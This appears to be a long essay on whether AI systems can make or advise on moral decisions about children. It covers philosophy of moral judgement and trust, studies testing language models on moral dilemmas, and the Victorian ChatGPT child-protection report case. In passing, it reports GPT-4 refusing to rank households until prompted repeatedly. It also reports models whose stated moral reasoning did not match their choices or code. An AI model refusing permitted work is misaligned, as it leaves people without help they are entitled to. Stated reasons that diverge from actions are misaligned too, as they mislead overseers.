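Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide how to fix his car. Brian and Charles are sensible, but Adam's behaviour is a caricature of moral thinking. Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to explain the difference. Anyone competent could do the mortgage sum for Brian, but the decision about the father is Adam's own. If Adam later thinks it was wrong, his remorse will be for what he did, and good advice will not excuse him.

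Sparrow thinks moral advice is personal too. A correct answer about an engine is worth the same whoever gives it, but moral advice gets much of its weight from the adviser's life and character, and from whether she speaks seriously and stands behind her words. A machine has no life to show that it understands what is at stake, and no face or body to show that it means what it says. Its advice is therefore worth the same as a book's. It may help Adam see the problem differently, but it cannot guide him as a wise friend could.

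Sparrow argues that a machine's decisions are never decisions for the machine. People can make sense of a man whose life is blighted by guilt or transformed by forgiveness, but Sparrow struggles to imagine them ever making sense of such a machine. He does not deny that machines can have better or worse effects. Nor is he saying that ethics is a matter of opinion, since Adam would have nothing to agonise about if every answer were as good as any other.

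In Sam's case, Sparrow's account gives a different result from the functionalist test. The thoughtful judge may be haunted for years if the placement fails, and even the bored judge may lie awake if she reads, ten years later, that Sam was harmed in foster care. The machine cannot be troubled in either way. Sparrow's account therefore groups the two judges together, apart from the machine, because it depends on what a decision could mean to whoever makes it, not on how carefully they made it this time.

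Sparrow's account fits Adam better than it fits a court. Adam is deciding about his own father, and part of the question is what kind of son he will be. A judge is supposed to set her own life aside so that another judge would reach the same result. If removal orders reflected each judge's history and character, Mnookin's worry about judges who rely on gut feeling would be stronger. Sparrow could rightly reply that even an impartial judge has to answer personally for her decision. But she could do that after using a machine's advice, provided she had thought about the case herself.

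The claim about advice is also too strong. An anonymous pamphlet against slavery could change a reader's mind by its arguments alone. Sparrow says that nobody can tell a wise machine from a foolish one, so neither word applies. But most readers could tell which advice was better if one system's response included the question of who would take Sam to see his mother after the move, and another's recommended removal because she was unemployed. The better advice might still be better only in the way that one book is better than another. Sparrow's point about remorse is harder to answer, because a language model can write an apology whether or not it feels any remorse.

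The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes the opposite view of blame. It argues that robots able to tell combatants from civilians will sometimes make mistakes, so engineers have good reason to build robots that recognise human blame and respond to it properly. A machine that changed its behaviour after people blamed it would be responding partly as a guilty person does. Sparrow would call this an imitation, since the machine would have nothing at stake. Sam's mother would also get little satisfaction from blaming it. None of the systems described so far depends on the machine being blameworthy, and who, if anyone, is to blame when a child is harmed is a separate problem.

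### What a moral answer could be correct about

Even the modest claim that a machine matches a good judge of moral questions assumes that some judges are good, and so that moral judgements can be right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about what makes them right.

Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. A machine's answer about Sam could then be correct even if every judge in the country disagreed. Relativists think a moral claim is true or false only by the standards of some society or person. The same answer could be right by English standards and wrong by Japanese ones, so the developer would have to say whose standards the machine applies. Expressivists think "Sam should leave" expresses an attitude, such as being in favour of his leaving, rather than describing a fact. A machine with no attitudes would then have nothing of its own to express, although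 it could still pass on the attitudes of the people who trained it.

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as the place "where thought becomes practical", with one aspect like belief and another like desire. If that is right, a machine would need both to make a moral judgement. A functionalist might attribute something like desire to any system that reliably steers towards an outcome, but many expressivists would require more.

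The Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars, was the largest attempt to find out what people want from machines in moral dilemmas. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a car that was bound to kill someone and chose which of two outcomes they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, and whether they were crossing legally. Sparing the young was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing more lives and sparing humans over animals. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so people chose the young about three times in four.

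Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others appointed by the transport minister, strictly prohibited distinguishing between potential victims by age, gender or physical or mental constitution. It added that a choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, so nobody can program an ethically unquestionable answer in advance. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not deserve blame. The commission thought that courts could judge such a case afterwards, but that programmers could not turn that judgement into a general rule. Germany wrote the ban on weighing victims by age into law in 2021, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021).

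Awad and colleagues stop short of saying that governments must follow the survey, but they say that a government which gives children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car kills some. The British bioethicist John Harris argues that most people wanting a car to do something does not make it right for the car to do it. Sparrow makes the same point with slavery, which majorities once accepted. For much of the twentieth century, Australian authorities took Aboriginal children from their families, and many officials believed that this was for the children's good. A machine trained to match those officials' decisions would have recommended more such removals.

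A realist can easily accept Harris's objection, since realists see the survey as at best weak evidence about what is right. The survey looks more useful to a relativist, but it doesn't give one answer, because the preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that includes many in Asia (World Economic Forum, 2018). German law is also evidence of German standards, and it conflicts with the survey. An expressivist would say that the survey records attitudes and that the commission expressed a different one. People then have to argue about which attitude to adopt, and counting how many people hold each one doesn't settle the argument.

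The survey also probably did not measure people's attitudes well. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally came from the survey's design, which resembled the philosophers' trolley problem. A developer who trained a car on the original answers might have built in a preference that the public does not hold. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) warns that some uses of dilemmas in machine ethics could have catastrophic consequences, though it finds others appropriate. Philosophers design many dilemmas so that thoughtful people will disagree, so these dilemmas are useful for studying why people disagree but are a poor source of correct answers.

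The same difficulty limits any attempt to show that a machine matches a good judge. In the easy case of the broken arm and the willing grandmother, people with very different views of ethics would agree that Sam should go, and a machine that left him at home would plainly have failed. In Sam's actual case, good judges could disagree. If they did, a machine whose decision matched one judge's would differ from another's, and its developer would have to choose which judge to count as right.

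## How language models perform on moral questions

Researchers who test language models on moral questions have to choose whose judgement counts as right. Some compare a model's answers with people's survey answers. Others ask readers to rate the model's advice, have experts score its reasoning, or reword a question to see whether the answer changes. None of these methods can prove a model right on a question that divides thoughtful people, but each can reveal particular faults.

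The field has moved quickly since 2021, when a system called Delphi gave moral verdicts on situations described in everyday language. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), early research reflected models' sudden leap from no ability to nearly full ability, while recent research focuses on what they still lack.

### Agreement with people's choices

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked nine language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to make 14 choices that earlier researchers had put to people. Each choice was between two patients for one donor kidney. The only information about the patients was their age, how much they drank before diagnosis and how many family members depended on them. The patients differed in one respect in nine of the choices and in several respects in the other five. Each model answered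 the full set 60 times.

Like most people, the models generally favoured the younger patient and the lighter drinker, but they agreed with people less about dependents. When the patients differed only in their number of dependents, most people chose the one with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models agreed with the majority in these cases, but not when the patients also differed in age and drinking. Many dependents are children, so the models departed from people's choices on the only fact about the patients that could reflect a child's interests.

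As with the Moral Machine survey, disagreeing with the majority does not make the models wrong, and favoring patients who have dependents arguably treats a childless patient's life as worth less. A hospital can still learn from the comparison that a model would apply values its patients do not share.

Dickerson and colleagues also found that the models' answers didn't reflect how much people disagreed. Across the 14 choices, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of a model's. The models rarely chose a coin flip when the researchers offered one. Part of this difference comes from comparing many people with one model asked repeatedly, since a single person asked 60 times might be just as consistent. But an agency that uses one model for every case gets that consistency across all its cases. If good judges would divide 60 to 40 in favor of removing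 Sam from his mother, a model that almost always recommends removal agrees with the majority but doesn't show that 40% would disagree. Further training on a small number of human decisions brought the models' choices closer to people's and made the models more likely to express indecision, though it did not fully reproduce people's uncertainty.

Small changes in how a case is presented can also affect models' judgments. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 kidney study by Murray and colleagues in which minor changes to the input altered how demographic groups fared in the models' rankings.

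### Ratings by readers and scores from experts

Models do well when readers judge their advice. According to Zhu and Lazar, 2025 work by Dillion and colleagues found that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. They also cite 2025 work by Kilov and colleagues in which judges rated models' moral reasoning at or above human level under favourable conditions.

These ratings measure what readers think of the advice. A reader who has not seen the case file can't tell when the advice leaves out the most important information in it. On a divisive question, an answer that mentions every side may also please more readers than one that reaches a decision, although a court needs a decision. Blind comparisons may not stay blind, because Dickerson and colleagues point to evidence that people can recognise a machine's moral reasoning from its wording and may give less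 weight to a decision they believe a machine made.

Expert scoring grades an answer on its content. For the 2025 benchmark MoReBench, philosophers wrote marking schemes for 1,000 dilemmas, with 10 to 30 criteria for each public dilemma. One criterion might be whether the answer identifies everyone affected. Another language model then checks whether an answer meets each criterion. This method suits disputed questions better than a survey does, because two answers can reach opposite conclusions and both score well.

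The models' scores on MoReBench were disappointing, which Zhu and Lazar thought was partly due to the test itself. They asked models to write the marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas, as philosophers had done for the test. The table shows how much of the philosophers' schemes the models covered, weighted by the importance of each criterion.

| Model | When writing a marking scheme | In an ordinary answer |
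|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model | 86% | 54% |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18 points on average. More than twice as many considerations appeared only in the models' schemes as appeared only in the philosophers'. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality much better than earlier results suggested.

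Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the models know which considerations matter. The case that models weigh them well is weaker, because a small model did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing marking schemes but far worse in ordinary answers. Listing considerations seems to be easier than turning them into a sound recommendation, which Zhu and Lazar accept is a different task. A social worker who asks for a draft report is setting the harder task, and there the three leading models' coverage of the considerations was 12 to 20 percentage points lower than when they were asked for a list.

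### Changing the wording but not the choice

Researchers can look for some faults without deciding what the right answer is. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) tests for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. It presents 218 scenarios in two versions each. In one version of a typical scenario, a friend will put down a badly injured deer if you tell him to. In the other, he will do it unless you stop him.

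Someone who thinks the deer should die answers yes to the first version and no to the second, and someone who thinks it should live answers the opposite. A model that answers no to both lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so its answers reflect a preference for doing nothing rather than a view about whether the deer should live.

The eight models, mostly small or older ones, varied widely. Gemma 3 12B answered no to both versions of 55% of the scenarios, GPT-4o mini did so for 45% and Gemini 2.0 Flash for only 6%. Within each family, the larger model was less biased. But Gemini 2.0 Flash answered yes to both versions 23% of the time, and that is as inconsistent as answering no to both. The average rate of this bias was 30% on the main set of scenarios, which the researchers had picked as likely to expose it, and about 17% on scenarios drawn at random from the whole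 pool. Prompts that led a model to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, but sometimes pushed the model towards acting in both versions. Lee and colleagues cite a smaller 2025 study by Cheung and colleagues, which found the bias stronger in language models than in people.

A court could test a model on Sam's case in the same way. In one version of the file, he would stay with his mother unless the judge signed an order. In the other, he would move to the foster couple the next day unless the judge stopped it. If the model recommended leaving things alone both times, its advice would depend on who had acted first. That is a serious fault in child protection, where an emergency removal can change a child's situation within hours and a court may not hear the full case for months.

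Irrelevant details can also change a model's answer. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Consistency alone is not enough, however, since a model that recommended removing every child would be consistent.

### Measuring competence apart from plausible answers

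Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains their warning about a "facsimile problem", in which a model may copy the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds, from the same work, that a model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints instead of a single stable one. Whether competence in this sense would amount to judgement is the philosophical dispute covered in the previous section, but an agency has a practical reason to care about it, because a model that reaches the right answer for bad reasons is likely to fail when the facts change.

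There is some evidence that what language models say about moral questions does not always match what they do. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted the moral language of 13 models by the stages psychologists use to describe how people's moral reasoning develops. The models nearly always used the language of the highest stages, whatever the dilemma, and in some of them the stated justification did not fit the choice. The study suggests testing models on dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the correct action. A similar gap appeared when Zhang and Coston requested hotline models. Many answers mentioned the effect of past screening decisions but supplied code that ignored it.

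Researchers disagree about what standard to use when measuring a model's moral competence. Kilov and colleagues score how well a model identifies, weights and combines the morally relevant features of a case, and compare the model with an ethicist. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes using no human standard and checking whether a model's judgements have the structure that coherent values would need. It argues that language-model agents lack this structure. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests one part of it, transitivity. Transitivity requires a model that ranks safety above family ties, and family ties above schooling, to also rank safety above schooling.

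Structural tests suit disputed questions because people who disagree about Sam can still agree that a model should not contradict itself. But a consistent ranking can be terrible. A model may also fail the test for a sound reason, since a good judge might put safety first when the danger is grave and schooling first when it is slight. A researcher would have to keep the size of each harm the same before calling a change in the ranking a contradiction.

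### Ranking families for scarce help

Pokharel and colleagues tested models on records of real people who needed housing support in St. Louis. The city, like others in the United States, has too little support for everyone who is homeless, so agencies ask each household a list of questions and turn the answers into a vulnerability score. The researchers had records for 698 families, 561 young people and 325 single adults.

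The records were confidential, so the team used two small models that could run on its own computers, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. The team showed each model about 40% of all possible pairs of households, one pair at a time, and asked which household should get longer-term housing. It then calculated a full ranking from the model's choices and repeated the process. The table shows the correlation between each model's two rankings, where 1 means the same order both times and 0 means no relation.

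| Group | Llama, first ranking against second | DeepSeek, first ranking against second |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A family near the top of one list could easily have been near the bottom of the other. Drawing different pairs each time may explain some of the change, but the method should give nearly the same order twice if a model applies consistent standards. The standards were inconsistent, since leaving a question blank, or where a household was sleeping, affected the rankings differently in each run.

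The rankings also barely correlated with the official scores (−0.20 to 0.22). This is weaker evidence against the models, because the official scores also have problems. Critics say the scores are biased against some groups. For families and young people, the scores predicted who received intensive help little better than chance, and the models did no better than the scores.

Larger models were more consistent. Pokharel and colleagues gave eight of them, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ten pairs of household profiles that earlier researchers had shown to 458 members of the public. GPT-4 at first refused on the grounds that it was not qualified, and answered only after repeated prompting. When asked about the same pair ten times, a model usually made the same choice. But much like the members of the public, the models followed no clear principle across pairs, sometimes favouring the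 household more likely to become homeless again and sometimes the one less likely to.

Given only a forecast of who would become homeless again, seven models consistently favoured the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 almost always favoured the higher-risk one. US homelessness services are supposed to put the most vulnerable first, so most of the models tended to go against the policy they would have been applying. The models were told only that agencies go by need and available resources, and they might have followed the policy if it had been stated plainly. An agency that did not spell out the policy could change who gets housing just by switching models.

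### Reading a family's case notes

A Canadian child welfare agency worried that it was staying involved with some families for too long. Staff and outside researchers tested whether a language model could help track each family's progress. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) uses 52,748 case notes on 720 families whose cases closed by June 2025. Most families had a plan listing activities, such as attending drug treatment or learning to manage anger. The model had to classify each note by whether it showed work on an activity in the plan.

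The team ran Llama 3.1 8B on its own machines, which kept the notes private. One researcher also read all 6,031 notes from 100 of the cases and asked colleagues at the agency about the doubtful ones. In the table, kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| How long the agency was involved | Agreement with the researcher | Kappa | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
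|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

The model did worst on the longer cases, which the agency most wanted help with. It usually erred by reporting progress that had not happened. If a plan told parents to develop a "safety plan", a term with a specific meaning in child welfare, the model counted almost any mention of safety as progress. It also credited one person with what another had done, because the researchers had removed names to protect the families. The human reader could often use pronouns and context to tell the parents apart. The model also missed real links, such as the one between a note that a woman was in hospital on a "Form 1" and the mental-health activity in her plan.

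A better model, or one given a glossary and text with the names left in, would probably avoid many of these mistakes. Other disagreements had no correct answer. In one case, the agency planned to find a mediator for a custody dispute between separated parents, but the caseworker reluctantly became the go-between who arranged the children's visits. Agency staff on the research team said that managers might not count this as progress, since mediation was not the caseworker's job, but that it could count because such help builds trust with a family. The label depends on what the agency thinks it owes the family, so some of the model's apparent errors may be disagreements that two social workers would also have. The study had only one main reader, so it could not measure how often social workers would disagree.

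The plans went out of date. A parent due to work on positive contact with a child might be placed under house arrest, and the caseworker would then have more urgent work to do. The notes would show little work on the plan, and a manager looking only at the model's count could wrongly conclude that the caseworker had neglected the case.

Moon and colleagues conclude that language models can help staff find information but cannot and should not replace their decisions. They tested only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is too little evidence for "cannot". Two of the other studies also used this model. It listed 86% of the philosophers' considerations in Zhu and Lazar's study, but it chose inaction in both versions of 49% of Lee and colleagues' scenarios. It also mislabelled about a quarter of the notes in the longer Canadian cases. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), a study of how algorithms share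 out scarce help, used the same model and method to label case notes, so its labels may contain similar errors.

### The Victorian court report

The best-documented failure in a real child's case happened in the Australian state of Victoria in 2023. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, describes it in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (September 2024).

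Police had charged a young child's parents in relation to sexual offences that were not against the child. Within days of learning of the charges, the child protection service obtained an interim court order removing the child from the parents' care. A worker then wrote the report the Children's Court would use to decide what should happen in the longer term. According to the report, the father had used a doll of the child's for sexual purposes. The report later counted the same doll among the parents' strengths, because they had provided "age-appropriate toys". It also referred to the parents' sexual behaviour as "alleged misconduct".

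The worker's team manager approved the report, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department read it, noticed the strange language and weak risk assessment, and suspected that ChatGPT had been used. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The worker, who has since resigned, admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, but denied entering personal information. OVIC did not believe the denial, partly because the passages that seemed to come from ChatGPT contained many names.

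The report did not change any decision by the service or the court about the child. The child was already out of the home when the worker wrote it, and the lawyer caught the problem early. OVIC still treated the incident as serious, because the report was meant to help a court judge the danger and instead played it down. The worker had also given a foreign company intimate information about the family. The parents and the child's carer said they felt anxious and overwhelmed when they learned of this.

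There were probably other such reports. The department reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them, such as gushing descriptions of parents and American spelling. The reviewers could not always tell ChatGPT's writing from poor work by staff, and they sometimes disagreed. They found no other case with the same potential to mislead a court about a child's safety. Across the department, nearly 900 employees, about 13% of the workforce, opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The department asked them how they used it, and ten replied.

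Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into finding the relevant facts, recognising how each one bears on the decision, weighing them, and recommending what to do. The Victorian report went wrong at the second step, when it listed the doll, a sign of danger, among the parents' strengths. This was not a hallucination, since the doll existed and the parents had given toys. The error came before the weighing step, so even perfect weighing could not have corrected it.

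It is harder to say how much of this was ChatGPT's fault, because neither OVIC nor the department could see what the worker typed. OVIC infers that the worker entered details of the case and that the system failed to grasp their context. If the worker pasted in the whole account, the model missed an obvious warning. If the worker entered only some notes about the home and asked for a paragraph on the parents' strengths, the model never received the fact that mattered. In either case, the worker and the manager had the full report, and neither corrected the passage.

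OVIC found that the department had broken its legal duties to keep personal information accurate and secure. It ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use such tools for their work, and to block 15 of them, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by 5 November 2024. The department also had to block Microsoft 365 Copilot, watch for new tools and report to OVIC every six months. Breaking the order would be a criminal offence. The department accepted the findings about its legal duties but called the case an isolated incident.

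In October 2024 the children's minister told the state's upper house that the department was carrying out the order (Parliament of Victoria, *Child protection*, 2024). OVIC has since put more emphasis on helping agencies use AI appropriately. Its commissioner told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that it now relies more on preliminary inquiries and less on formal investigations (Parliament of Victoria, *Performance of the Victorian Integrity Agencies 2023/24 and 2024/25*, 2026). The order required the blocks to stay in place until 5 November 2026 but set no end date for the instruction to staff. The end date for the blocks has passed, and no extension appears to have been published.

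### Whether a newer model would repeat the mistake

OVIC explained the mistake by saying that language models predict likely words and do not reason or understand context. It also said that its position was based on the tools' limitations at the time and might change if models became better at understanding context. OVIC therefore left open the possibility that later models would be less likely to make the same mistake.

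They have probably become better at it. A model that can list nearly 90% of the considerations philosophers raise would very likely see what was wrong with the doll if someone gave it both passages and asked about the risks to the child. But the worker did not ask about those risks. A request for a polished paragraph about the parents' strengths encourages a model to look for strengths, and the lower scores for ordinary answers suggest that models leave out considerations nobody asks about. A model also could not catch the problem if the worker did not tell it what the father did.

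A proper test would use the task that staff actually set. Researchers could write realistic case files, each containing a warning sign and an innocent mention of the same object or person. The two passages would be side by side in some files and 100 pages apart in others. The model would draft the section on the parents' strengths. In a matching set of files, an object such as a doll would be harmless, so that a model couldn't pass by treating every toy as suspicious. In another set, the model would receive only part of the file, without the warning, to test whether it asks for the rest before praising the parents.

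The doll would be a poor test now, since newer models may have learned about the case from OVIC's report. The researchers would need many unpublished warning signs, such as a lock on the outside of a bedroom door or expensive presents from an uncle. Experienced social workers would write drafts from the same files, and experts would mark all the drafts without knowing who or what wrote them. Without the human drafts, the researchers couldn't tell whether a model that missed one warning sign in 50 was more dangerous than the staff it was helping.

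The test would also have to be large. If a model makes this kind of mistake in a share r of its drafts, the chance of seeing none in n independent drafts is (1 − r)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a set of 300 drafts would contain no such mistakes about 5% of the time. Finding none in 300 drafts would therefore be good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but a service that writes 2,000 reports a year could still produce up to 20 with a mistake as bad as the one about the doll. OVIC said that any request to relax its order would need "the highest standards of verifiable evidence". A test of this kind might meet that standard, though a few impressive demonstrations would not.

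## What it means to trust a machine with a child

If a language model passed a test of this kind, a social worker would have good reason to expect sound drafts from it. Whether she should trust it is a separate question, because trust involves more than reliance. People rely on both kettles and friends, but they feel betrayed when a friend gives away a secret and not when a kettle breaks.

### Reliance and trust

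The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), separates trust from reliance. Relying on something means expecting it to behave in a certain way, while trusting someone means depending on their good will, which gives them a chance to do harm, and being confident that they will not take it. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could rely on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

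People often rely on others they do not trust. After a poisoning scare, customers may keep buying food from the only shop in town because they expect its new security guards to deter the poisoner. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier writes. Similarly, a mother under investigation may expect the agency to arrange her visits with her son because a court ordered it to, even though she believes its staff wish her ill.

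On Baier's account, trust also involves discretion. One person lets another look after something she cares about and leaves some of the decisions to them. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents left to him, however kind his intentions. Discretion also makes trust dangerous, because someone who abuses it can pass off the harm as an honest mistake.

Baier thought that moral philosophers had paid too much attention to contracts between equal adults and too little to an infant's trust in a parent. An infant cannot assess the parent, negotiate terms or leave. Babies normally trust from the start, until something destroys that trust. In the best case, love makes a parent worthy of this trust, because a loving parent who harmed the child would be harming something she herself values.

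People need to rely on a predictive risk model rather than trust it. It applies the same formula to every family, so it has no discretion to abuse, and nobody seriously thinks it wishes children well or ill. A chatbot is a harder case because it responds to a child's secret in ways that nobody wrote down in advance. The question of whether a machine could ever have goodwill depends on unsettled disputes about machine judgement, but a parent or an agency can still decide whether to rely on a chatbot by finding out how it behaves.

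Baier counts firms among the things that people can trust, so people can trust the company behind a machine even if they can only rely on the machine itself. Earp and colleagues describe relationships with chatbots as "layered", because the company that provides the chatbot shapes every conversation. The question "can AI be trusted with children?" is therefore about both whether people can rely on the machine and whether they can trust the company or agency that runs it. If a chatbot misreads a girl's message and nobody warns her parents, the machine has failed them. The company has also betrayed them if it knew that this often happened and advertised the warnings anyway.

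Children may not draw this distinction. A lonely thirteen-year-old may trust the chatbot itself, as she would a friend. Baier accepts that people can trust someone who never invited that trust, but suggests that proper trust should survive both sides becoming aware of it. A company could apply Baier's test by asking whether the girl would still confide in its chatbot if she knew who might read her words and when they would contact her parents.

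How much people trust something is poor evidence that they should. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill says that trust is only the response, and that people have to judge trustworthiness. This means judging honesty, competence and reliability, according to the British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency*, a record of a session she introduced. Tests can measure a machine's competence and reliability, but honesty is mainly a demand on the people who describe what the machine can do. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture, O'Neill argues that an audit is not worth having if it encourages trust in the untrustworthy. The same is true of a safety feature that reassures parents without protecting their children.

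### When reliance is justified

Anyone who relies on a machine in a decision about a child needs a track record on similar cases, knowledge of how the machine fails, a way to correct it, and some assurance that its makers' interests do not conflict with the child's.

A system's overall record can hide poor performance on hard cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, including 891 of the 900 easy ones but only 59 of the 100 hard ones. A caseworker seldom needs help with easy cases, so the 59% matters more to her than the 95%. The record must also come from using the machine in a similar role. The Colorado trial provides a track record for showing a score to a team of social workers, but not for basing decisions on the score alone.

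A worker who knows how a tool fails can allow for it, as the Colorado teams did by concentrating on the new report, which the score didn't include. A language model's failures are harder to learn, partly because companies replace their models so often. Staff who have spent a year learning where one version goes wrong may have to start again after an update.

Someone also has to notice errors in time to correct them. False positives tend to be noticed, because the family complains or the investigator finds a healthy child, but a false negative can go unnoticed for years. An agency that waits for complaints will learn mostly about its needless investigations. To find the children it missed, it might have to visit a random sample of the families that the machine rated as safe, which would mean disturbing some families to protect children in others.

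No company loves a child as a good parent does, but people can still rely on one that has another reason to protect the child. In Baier's example, customers can rely on a shopkeeper to guard against poisoners because he wants to protect his profits. A software company has a similar motive if it will lose its contract when auditors find that its software missed too many children in danger. Relying on a company is dangerous when it gains from something bad for the child, as it might if it earned more the longer a lonely teenager talked to its chatbot. Public agencies have conflicts of interest too. A child's death can end a manager's career and a needless investigation rarely does, so managers may want a lower threshold for investigating than families would choose.

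How strictly to apply these conditions depends on what the machine does. A county could accept a short track record for a tool that reminds staff to check school attendance, but it should want a very long one before it lets any system decide whether to remove a child from home.

### Deferring to a machine about right and wrong

It is normal for a caseworker to take a radiologist's word that a toddler's arm is broken. But many philosophers are troubled by moral deference, even when the adviser is good. Moral deference means accepting a conclusion about what ought to be done because someone or something else reached it.

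In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills imagines a woman called Eleanor who enjoys meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know this. But she lacks moral understanding, the ability to explain why it is wrong and to work out the answer in a new case where the reasons are different. Without that understanding, she cannot fully act for the reasons that make her action right.

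The American philosopher Sarah McGrath focuses on what she calls pure moral deference, which means trusting someone's moral judgment itself, not just their knowledge of the facts. People happily defer to others about medicine and car repairs, so if there are moral truths to be known, it is puzzling that deferring about them seems so strange. In later work, she argues that this is partly because moral expertise is hard to check. Anyone can test a weather forecaster by looking out of the window the next day, but we have no similar test of who was right about a moral question.

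The Israeli philosopher David Enoch replied to such worries in "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014). He imagines that he tends to support his country's wars at first and regret it later, while a friend judges them better from the start. When the next war comes, he thinks he should defer to his friend, because doing so lowers the risk that he will support something terribly wrong. Deferring may leave him with less understanding than he would like, but he thinks it would be self-indulgent to protect his own understanding while other people bear the risk.

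Suppose a caseworker called Ruth disagrees with a system that has usually been right. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether a boy is in serious danger, her problem is one of ordinary reliance. Let s be the share of cases the system gets right and c the share Ruth gets right. If their errors are independent, the share of their disagreements in which the system is right is

s(1 − c) / [s(1 − c) + c(1 − s)].

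The system's general record is a reason for Ruth to defer only if the boy's case resembles the ones on which the system did well. If the system is right 95% of the time, as in the earlier example, and Ruth is right 80% of the time, the system is right in about five out of six of their disagreements. But suppose the boy's case is one of the hard ones, where the system is right 59% of the time and Ruth 70%. Then the system is right in fewer than four out of ten disagreements, and Ruth should trust her own judgment.

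Now suppose that Ruth and the system agree on the facts. Both put the risk of serious neglect in the next year at 15%, and both expect the boy to miss his father badly if he leaves. The system recommends removal, and Ruth thinks that would be wrong. Hills's argument suggests that Ruth should not simply sign. She could not tell the father why his son had to go, except that a machine recommended it, and she would be no better at recognising the next case in which a child should stay. On Enoch's argument, the boy is what matters, and if the system really is the better moral judge, Ruth would be putting his childhood at risk in order to keep relying on her own judgement.

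Enoch seems right that the boy's interests come before Ruth's moral development, but it is hard to know whether the system is the better judge. An agency can count injuries, but as McGrath's point implies, it cannot count correct moral decisions in the same way. Enoch's example suggests a partial solution. Ruth could review her past disagreements with the system and count how often she later came to think it had been right. If she did in most cases, she would have some reason to doubt her first reaction this time. But she might have changed her mind only because she had grown used to the system's judgments, so the evidence would be stronger if colleagues who had never used the system reviewed the same cases.

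Ruth can often avoid the choice by asking for reasons. If the system points out that the boy has barely learned to speak, and she sees that this matters more than she had thought, she has changed her mind rather than deferred. Hills does not object to such advice. If Ruth still disagrees and has to decide today, it makes sense to look for an option she can reverse. Leaving the boy at home with a visit every other day might protect him while she gets a second opinion, and it lowers the risk of a grave wrong whether she or the system is right.

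### What ChatGPT does with a secret

Teenagers will sometimes tell a chatbot things that a parent would want to know. Suppose Maya, who is fifteen, tells ChatGPT that she has been hurting herself and sometimes wants to die, and asks it not to tell her mother. Baier says someone who confides in a friend trusts her to listen, keep the matter private, and usually not act on it without asking first. But the friend has some discretion about when to share what she has heard. OpenAI has to decide in advance how ChatGPT will use that discretion.

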